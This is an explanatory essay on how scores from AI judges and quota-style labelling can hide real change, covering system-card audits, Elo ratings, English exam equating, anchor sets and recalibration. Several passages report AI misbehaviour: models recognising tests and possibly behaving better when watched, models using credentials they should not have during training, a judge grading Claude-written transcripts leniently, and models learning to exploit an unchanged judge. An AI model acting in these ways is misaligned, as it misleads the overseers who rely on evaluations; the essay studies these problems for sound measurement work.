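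Suppose an evaluator must label 20 transcripts as serious failures each month, and there are 10 serious failures in March and 40 in June. Even if it ranks the transcripts perfectly, it will wrongly label 10 transcripts in March and miss 20 serious failures in June. A manager who looks only at the monthly totals won't see that failures have quadrupled. If the ranking were imperfect, even more of the labels would be wrong, but the totals would be the same.

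Looser rules avoid some of these errors:

| Rule | Labels in March (10 failures) | Labels in June (40 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 20, of which 10 are wrong | 20, with 20 failures missed |
| At most 2% (a cap) | 10 | 20, with 20 failures missed |
| At least 2% | 20, of which 10 are wrong | 40 |
| A stated standard, with no quota | 10 | 40 |

A cap prevents a flood of alarms, but it takes effect only when there are more failures than usual, which is when the developer most needs an accurate count. As with grades, a larger group wouldn't help, because the true share of failures has changed.

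An absolute standard can reveal the trend even when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge flags 80% of serious failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other transcripts. It will report about 13 failures in March and 37 in June, which shows a clear rise even though both totals are wrong.

This can also fail if the judge becomes more lenient in the meantime. A judge that in June catches only 25% of serious failures, and wrongly labels 0.3% of the rest, would again report about 13. The developer would have to find out that the judge had changed. With the exact quota, the total stays at 20 even if the judge is perfect and never changes.

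The developer can keep the fixed workload but drop the fixed label. Each month, staff read the 20 transcripts with the most worrying relative scores, judge each against a stated standard, and record how many contain serious failures. In March they find 10. In June they find 20, which suggests that there are more further down the list. To check, they could also read a random sample of the other 980 transcripts. In June, 20 of those contain serious failures, so a sample of 100 would include at least one about 89% of the time, while a sample of 20 would include one only about a third of the time.

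### What AI judges' scores mean in system cards

In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a behavioral audit in which an AI investigator puts the model into a simulated situation, such as a user asking for help with fraud, and tries different approaches. A separate AI judge then scores the model's behavior on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. The judge was Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the models being compared.

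The judge scores almost every session on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that some averages therefore depend on the mix of scenarios and are hard to interpret in absolute terms. If a model scores 9 for fraud in the 5% of scenarios that invite it and 1 in the others, its average is 1.4. Doubling the share of fraud scenarios raises the average to 1.8, even though the model hasn't changed. Someone who sees only the average of 1.4 could also miss that the model helps with fraud nearly every time it is asked.

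Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. For a fair comparison, the developer has to retest the earlier model with the same scenarios, investigator, judge and instructions. Copying the old score from the earlier model's system card isn't enough, because the audit changes between versions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the version Anthropic used in April 2026, describes 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, roughly half as many as in September. Even with the same setup, the conversations will differ somewhat because the investigator reacts to what each model does.

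Training results show how much the choice of tasks matters. Anthropic searched training records for cases in which models looked for or used passwords and other credentials they shouldn't have had. On a fixed set of older tasks, every model did this in less than 0.01% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 never did. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, including newer ones, the figure was 0.43%. Comparing that figure with the earlier models' results on the older tasks would make the behavior appear to have become more than 40 times as common.

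Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when it is told that Claude wrote them. If Anthropic used it as the next judge in tests that revealed the author, and it was equally lenient toward every Claude model, the ranking among Claude models wouldn't change. But they would look better compared with other companies' models and would more easily meet an absolute standard.

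Developers sometimes replace a test because nearly every model does well on it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives this reason for introducing harder conversations, chosen because its existing models didn't yet handle them ideally. OpenAI cautions that error rates on this test don't represent average use. The selection can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 5% of conversations, but not always the same ones. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the new model will do better even though the two are equally reliable. OpenAI also took the earlier models' scores from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it first released.

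A fair comparison also assumes that a test works equally well on both models, which is doubtful if one of them recognizes more often that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on this awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge used evidence from the model's internal activity to score, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated each situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

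Those figures were able to rise because the judge applied a stated standard. If it had flagged the top third of each model's transcripts, all four models would have had the same result. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. If models behave better when they recognize a test, part of a newer model's good score may come from recognizing more tests.

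### Better than the last model

Release announcements often describe safety in relative terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on the behavioral audit. Such a comparison helps customers choose between models, but it doesn't establish that the best model is safe enough.

The two kinds of assessment can move in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the audit, yet in the same system card Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Ranking the model against its predecessors wouldn't have produced that estimate, or Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but couldn't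 replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with being far more careful than its competitors but adds that "reality does not grade on a curve". He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agrees that the model probably appears more aligned than any before it. Yudkowsky compares it to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service exams, who would write the best essays on Confucian ethics by predicting what the examiner wanted to read. On this view, a record score may reflect greater ability and be weak evidence of what the model would do outside the test. An absolute score from the same test has the same weakness, so a stated standard is unreliable if the evidence behind it is weak.

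Relative release rules can also let standards slip gradually. Suppose a developer allows each new model to score up to 0.1 points worse than the one before, because a difference that small could be chance. After ten releases, the newest model could score a full point worse than the original without any release breaking the rule. Holding every new model to the same limit would prevent this, as long as the judge and the test stayed the same.

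### Rankings with changing competitors

A model can fall from third place to eighth in a ranking because five better ones have appeared. Elo ratings have the same problem, even though they take the strength of each opponent into account. Each comparison adds as many points to one rating as it takes from the other, so the average doesn't change when all the competitors improve.

New competitors can lower the ratings of models that haven't changed. Suppose ten models have an average rating of 1,000. Ten newcomers join, also starting at 1,000, but each beats the average older model 76% of the time, which corresponds to a 200-point lead. After enough comparisons, the newcomers will average about 1,100 and the older models about 900. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests treating a gap of less than 50 points as practically a tie. By that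 rule, the 100-point drop would look like a real decline, although the older models are as good as before.

Stretching the ratings to a fixed scale, as Huang and Zhou did, makes scores depend on the pool in another way. If ratings from 1,200 to 1,800 are stretched to a scale of 1 to 10, a paper rated 1,550 scores 6.25 and passes a threshold of 6. If an outstanding paper rated 2,000 joins the pool, the first paper's score drops to 4.9 and it fails, even if its rating stays the same. The top-rated paper would get a 10 even if every paper in the pool were bad.

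New competitors can reverse the order of two old ones. Huang and Zhou cite research showing that AI judges' preferences can be circular, so that a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If many competitors like C join, B will win most of its comparisons and A will lose most, so B will overtake A even though the judge still prefers A to B.

Keeping part of the pool constant can help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment that used Elo to grade people's work "on a curve", with a separate tournament for each version of the task. Ratings from separate tournaments aren't directly comparable, so the researchers measured each rating against a control group of less educated participants who did the same version. If the control group averages 950 in one version and 1,000 in another, with a standard deviation of 100 in both, a rating of 1,050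 is one standard deviation above the control group in the first version and half of one in the second. These adjusted scores are comparable only if the control groups are equally good. If one control group were stronger, the other participants who did that version would appear weaker than they were.

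## Anchor sets and recalibration as an alternative

A developer can check the evaluator instead of fixing the distribution of scores. An anchor set is a fixed collection of items, usually with trusted human scores, that the evaluator re-scores from time to time. If its scores for these items change by more than chance would explain, the evaluator has changed. Recalibration uses a rule fitted on items that two evaluators have both scored to convert one's scores to the other's scale. Exam boards have long faced a similar problem, because each year's students take a different exam.

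### Equating exams

Test equating corrects for differences in difficulty between versions of an exam. One way to do this is to include some of the same questions in both versions. Suppose last year's students averaged 60 marks on the whole exam and 12 out of 20 on the shared questions, while this year's students average 66 on the new exam and also 12 on the shared questions. The two groups seem equally able, so the new exam is about 6 marks easier, and a grade that required 70 marks last year should require about 76. If this year's students had averaged 14 on the shared questions, at least part of the increase would come from better students. The shared questions link the two exams, just as answers scored by several raters link those raters in the many-facet Rasch model.

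England uses this method within a single year. In some subjects, GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16, have an easier and a harder tier with questions in common. Ofqual, the exams regulator, requires exam boards to link the tiers at grades 4 and 5 (9 is the highest grade and 1 the lowest) where enough students take each tier (*Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England*, 2026). The usual method is chained equipercentile linking. If 60% of easier-tier students scored below a given mark on their paper, the board finds the mark on the shared questions that 60% of the same students scored below. It then works out what percentage of harder-tier students scored below that shared-question mark, and finds the mark on the harder paper that the same percentage scored below.

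Repeating questions from year to year is more difficult, because students practise on past papers.

### Predicting grades from earlier results

England relies mainly on students' earlier results to compare one year with another. Under a policy called comparable outcomes, exam boards predict what share of this year's students should reach each key grade and normally set the grade boundaries to match. Suppose that in a reference year 30% of students had strong earlier results, and 60% of them got at least a grade 7, compared with 10% of the rest. Overall, 25% of that year's students reached the grade. If the share with strong earlier results is 40% this year, the prediction rises to 30%.

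Ofqual wanted to stop a kind of drift that examiners' judgement had allowed. Ofqual's *Setting GCSE, AS and A Level Grade Standards* (2014) cites the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt's explanation of this drift. When a new syllabus begins, teachers and students don't yet know it well and results suffer, so examiners lower the grade boundaries to be fair. The next year they compare the work with this lowered standard, although students are now better prepared, and more of them get high grades. Each new syllabus can lower the standard further. Since 2011, Ofqual has required exam boards to put comparable outcomes first for A levels, the exams taken at 18. The long rise in top grades then stopped.

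The policy resembles a forced curve, but the share of students who get each grade can change. Ofqual's *Setting the bar* (2013) explains that it doesn't fix these shares because fixed shares can't reflect a different mix of students or real improvement. Ofqual's *Stakeholder Newsletter* (2026) says there is no quota and no cap on top grades. An exam board can also depart from the prediction if it has compelling evidence that the work at the predicted boundary is better or worse than the year before, according to Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* (2026).

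In practice, exam boards have little room to depart from the prediction. In most GCSE subjects with more than 3,000 entries from schools in the comparison, a board must give a full technical explanation if its results at grade 7 or 4 differ from the prediction by more than one percentage point. Good evidence of real improvement is also hard to find. Ofqual accepts that examiners can't tell from students' work whether a boundary belongs at 62, 63 or 64 marks, so they would miss a gradual improvement. Students' earlier results don't help, because they only show how able the students were before the course. Ofqual has conceded that the policy can make real improvement harder to reward.

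The predictions were weaker than usual in 2026. The GCSE students of 2025 and 2026 had no scores from the national tests at the end of primary school, which the government cancelled during the pandemic (FFT Education Datalab). Boards instead based GCSE predictions on the same schools' 2024 results. *The impact of the failure to account for KS2 cohort effects*, a study of this method, recommends adding schools' primary test data to make grading fairer.

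### The National Reference Test

England also has a direct check on whether students' performance has changed. Since 2017, a sample of students has taken the National Reference Test in English or mathematics a few months before their GCSEs. NFER's *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (2026) explains that the researchers who run the test set its baseline by taking the percentages of students who reached three GCSE grades in 2017 and finding the matching levels on the test. If more students reach one of those levels in a later year, performance has probably improved.

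More than 13,500 students from 350 schools took the National Reference Test in 2026. The table shows the percentages at two grades, as estimated in Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026).

| Subject | Grade 4 or above, 2017 | Grade 4 or above, 2026 | Grade 7 or above, 2017 | Grade 7 or above, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | 69.9 | 66.1 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Mathematics | 70.7 | 71.6 | 19.9 | 23.9 |

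The rise at grade 7 in mathematics and the fall at grade 4 in English were both larger than chance was likely to produce. Ofqual made exam boards set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 in mathematics than they otherwise would have, so slightly more students got high grades. It made no adjustment in English because it saw no clear and sustained trend. It had also made no adjustment in mathematics in 2019, 2024 or 2025, although results were already significantly above those of 2017. Ofqual says in *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) that the mathematics improvement is now a genuine change in what students know and can do.

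The test has no effect on students' own grades, and those who took it in 2026 reported trying less hard than those in 2017. Ofqual estimates that the drop in effort explains some but not most of the fall in English, and none of the rise in mathematics.

The National Reference Test gives the same questions to different students, so its results can show whether students have improved. An AI judge's anchor set is instead a fixed set of answers that are scored again when the judge changes, and any difference in the scores can show whether the standard has moved.

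### Did the product change, or the judge?

Li's method, from June 2026, uses anchors to monitor an AI product already in use. A cheap AI judge scores all of the product's answers, and a stronger judge scores about 30% of them. One monitor uses these scores to detect drops in quality. A second monitor checks the stronger judge. After every fifth answer, that judge re-scores a random one of 200 anchors, and a program compares the result with the anchor's human-assigned score.

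The comparison works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human score. Li converts the gap between them to

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

so that g is 0.5 when the judge agrees with people and lower when the judge is stricter. Let q be the average of g for the original judge. A bet that the judge has become stricter starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, and each re-scoring multiplies the money by

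$$1+\lambda\,(q-g)$$

where λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average. If it has become stricter, the money tends to grow. Suppose the original judge agreed with people (q = 0.5), the current one scores 0.2 lower on every anchor (g = 0.4), and λ is 1. The money then grows by 10% each time and passes 100 after 49 re-scorings, or about 245 answers from the product.

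A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the team can check the evidence as often as it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm. When the judge scores five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, the monitor makes ten bets, one in each direction for each quality. If it raises an alarm when any bet reaches 100, the total risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

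An ordinary z-test lacks this protection. It checks whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce, usually with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test. Twenty independent tests would therefore produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. When Li repeated a z-test after every re-scored anchor, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% of such runs on a second dataset. The betting method raised a false alarm in 3% of runs on both datasets.

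The two monitors together lead to a verdict:

| Quality monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change found |
| No alarm | Alarm | The judge changed |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or within a set waiting period | The judge changed |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of the waiting period | The product got worse |

The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the quality monitor first. If both the judge and the product have changed, the verdict is that the judge changed. The team then has to recalibrate before it can trust any verdict on the product.

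### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, with 60 simulated runs of 1,200 items for each condition. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, typically about 500 items after it happened. The method never attributed the change to the product, but this was partly guaranteed because a more lenient judge can't trigger a monitor that detects only falling scores.

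In a harder test of the method, Li told the same judge model to mark more strictly, and in half of the 120 runs with chatbot answers the product also got worse. With a waiting period of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product alone in 29 runs. With 300 items, it did so in 10 runs and correctly identified a changed judge in the other 110; the only drawback of the longer wait is the delay. On summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the method was right in all 120 runs.

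The number of anchors matters a great deal. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring after every 20th item, the method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 runs. It is also less reliable at detecting a decline in product quality. In the chatbot test, it detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs and mostly reported no change in the rest.

The full system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the product. The anchors account for only 20 of the 64 percentage points. At Li's prices, the 240 re-scorings in a run cost about 37 cents, not counting the cost of having people score the anchors initially.

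### Two ways to convert scores

The anchors can also supply a rule for converting a judge's scores to the human scale. The simplest rule adds or subtracts the average difference. A slightly better one matches both the average and the spread. If the judge's scores for the anchors have mean μ_J and standard deviation σ_J, and the human scores have μ_H and σ_H, a score of x becomes

$$\mu_H+\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_J}\,(x-\mu_J)$$

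Quantile matching replaces each score with the human score at the same position in the ranking. If F_J(x) is the share of the judge's anchor scores at or below x, and F_H is the same for human scores, the converted score is

$$F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(x)\big)$$

Suppose people and a judge have both given ten anchors a score out of 10. The judge's scores average 7.3 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the human scores average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.73.

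| Judge's score | Anchors with that score | Human scores at the same positions | Converted by mean and spread | Converted by quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3, 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 7, 7, 7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9.3 | 9 |

Quantile matching can capture an uneven relationship between the two scales, such as the large gap between the human 3s and 6s. Matching by mean and spread needs less data because it estimates only two numbers.

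*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 conversion methods on five sets of human ratings, all on five-point scales. A version of quantile matching that updates as new human scores arrive did best overall, reducing the judges' typical error by about 31%, to 0.53 points. But the judges' rankings agreed with people's no better than before, because the conversion keeps scores in the same order. On one dataset, where every task had its own marking criteria, none of the methods worked well.

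Far fewer anchors may be enough for matching by mean and spread. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) recommend a fixed set of 32 recorded conversations, rated by the speakers, in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. They fitted a conversion for each judge on recordings of people talking to each other, then applied it unchanged to 200 phone calls about flights, most of them with an AI agent. The average distance between judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29.

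That made the judges' scores comparable but no more accurate. When Züfle and colleagues asked in which of two calls the task was handled better, always picking the shorter call was right 65% of the time. No judge did better than that, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time.

### A measured distribution and a quota

Quantile matching gives the converted anchor scores the same distribution as the human ones, which can make it look like a forced curve. But that distribution comes from people scoring those particular anchors. In the example, the 3s, 6s, 7s and 9s are the scores people gave ten real answers, and the developer makes no assumption about how many future answers will deserve each score.

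Suppose the product improves and the judge scores ten new answers, giving two 7s, five 8s and three 9s. The quantile rule in the table converts these to two 6s, five 7s and three 9s, which average 7.4. The human scores for the anchors averaged 6.0, so the improvement remains visible.

If the developer refits the rule to every new batch, so that each batch has the same mean and spread as the human anchor scores, the new answers will average 6.0 again. So will every later batch, however good or bad it is. The developer may not notice that the rule has become a quota, because the formula hasn't changed and the target still comes from human scores.

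Never refitting is also a mistake. If the judge becomes a point more lenient, the old rule will give the same answers higher converted scores. The developer should refit the rule when the judge's scores for the anchors change, and keep it when only the scores for new work change. England's system similarly keeps grade shares close to the prediction until the National Reference Test gives good evidence that students have changed.

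### Repairs to essay scores

Sunkavalli tested recalibration on judges that score Brazilian practice essays. The table shows the judges' typical error, in points out of 1,000, on essays not used to fit the recalibration.

| Method | Essays used for fitting | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
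| Mean and spread | 100 | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough for most of the possible improvement, but the remaining error was large because the correction doesn't fix a judge's errors on particular essays. Quantile matching did worse here than in the tests by Subasic and colleagues. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible, since 100 essays give little information about each part of a 1,000-point scale, while a five-point scale has only five scores to convert.

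Recalibration works much better for averages. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 made the same essays appear 133 points worse. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version separately on 100 essays, the false decline shrank to 0.1 points on average. For a school that did this once, the error would depend on which essays it chose, but it would be within 13 points about 95% of the time.

Detecting such a change takes fewer essays. Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point change between two versions of Claude Opus, needed about 100 essays. The false-alarm rate was 4% to 6% for a single comparison, so a school that repeated the check every week would have the same problem as with Li's z-test.

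Decisions about individual students remain risky after calibration. Before calibration, the severe judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, based on the human scores and a pass mark of 600. Calibration on 100 essays cut that share to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions alone.

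### Checking a new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge replaces an old one. The audit covers three questions in order, one for each kind of change they found in research-proposal scores.

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half of the scores are identical, or good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
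| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two rankings by the same version | Re-score everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the level changed? | The versions disagree about more than 10% of items at the pass mark | Recalibrate |

The order of the questions matters because recalibration can't fix the first two problems. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion between old and new scores on their whole pool of 220 proposals. For both Qwen and Gemma, this conversion accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed, and chance explains only part of that variation.

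The average difference was easier to correct for Qwen, whose scores had mostly moved up together. A conversion fitted on 40 or more proposals from the pool typically removed over three quarters of it. For Gemma, conversions fitted on 80 proposals usually removed less than two thirds, because the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher.

Conversions fitted on 24 anchors failed for both models, partly because the old Gemma's scores for these anchors all fell within two points, which left too little information about the rest of the scale. Anchors should therefore include weak, middling and strong work, and some should come from the ordinary material that the judge will score.

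Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tested them unchanged on two later replacements. The audit recommended recalibration for both. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, they checked this recommendation on a larger set of proposals. The two versions gave different pass/fail results for 33% of proposals, and recalibration reduced that to 19%. They didn't run this check for the other replacement, between two DeepSeek models.

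### Leaked and outdated anchors

An anchor set loses its value if its items and their human scores were in the judge's training data. The judge could then score the anchors accurately without being any better at scoring new work. Public datasets are especially risky. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen recognized 29% of their proposals, compared with 12% for the older one. Scores changed more for the recognized proposals, but these were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause. Sunkavalli found no sign of memorized essays, though the test could detect only fairly exact copying. Keeping the anchors private helps, but a developer who uses another company's judge has to send them to that company for every re-scoring.

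Anchors can also stop resembling the work being judged. If users start asking a chatbot mostly about code, anchors about travel won't show that the judge has started scoring code answers too high. Li's monitor combines all topics, so it would be slow to detect a change in only one. A correction fitted on one kind of work may also be wrong for another. Sunkavalli found that judges' severity relative to people differed by up to 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays.

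Human standards change too. An answer that people rated highly two years ago may seem mediocre beside current ones, or a company may have changed its policy on what a good answer is. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors from time to time. But if the new annotators are more lenient than the old ones, their labels will make every later score more lenient too. Having the new annotators re-score some old anchors without seeing the earlier scores would reveal the difference.

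Small errors can also build up if a developer links each anchor set only to the one before it, much as English examiners lowered their standard step by step. Ofqual reduces this risk by comparing each year's National Reference Test results with those from 2017 instead of the previous year's. The starting point has to be sound, however, and students do unusually badly in the first year of a new exam, so Ofqual allowed for this before accepting that performance in mathematics had really improved.

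### Changes that look like improvement

Anchor sets can't detect when a model has learned to exploit a judge that hasn't changed. The judge still gives the old answers the same scores, so the anchor scores stay flat while the new answers' scores rise. In Zhou's experiment, where wrong answers became more convincing, re-scoring old answers would have shown no drift.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, asks how much the scores alone can reveal in this situation. Many developers reduce a judge's opinion on each criterion to pass or fail. Cole treats each verdict as a comparison of a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 6 and four answers have hidden scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. If training changes these scores to 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7, all four are closer to the cutoff, but two answers still pass and two still fail.

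A middle grade can reveal the change. If scores between 4.5 and 6 count as partly meeting the criterion, the first answer moves from "not met" to "partly met". Cole constructed 14 such changes using the scores of a model trained on mathematics and science problems. All 14 were visible with three grades but not with pass/fail verdicts. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect the larger changes at least 96.5% of the time, though this assumes the tester knows the exact distribution of scores before and after the change.

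A scale with more grades solves only part of the problem. If training makes answers sound more competent, every criterion's score may rise in the same proportions as it would if the answers had improved, and then even a continuous scale can't separate the two cases. In one of Cole's constructed examples, two models had identical grades on all seven criteria, but their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Cole searched for an exact match of this kind among answers from ordinary training and found none, so such matches may be rare. A developer who wants to rule one out needs evidence that doesn't come from the judge, such as an answer key or fresh human scores for a sample of the new answers.
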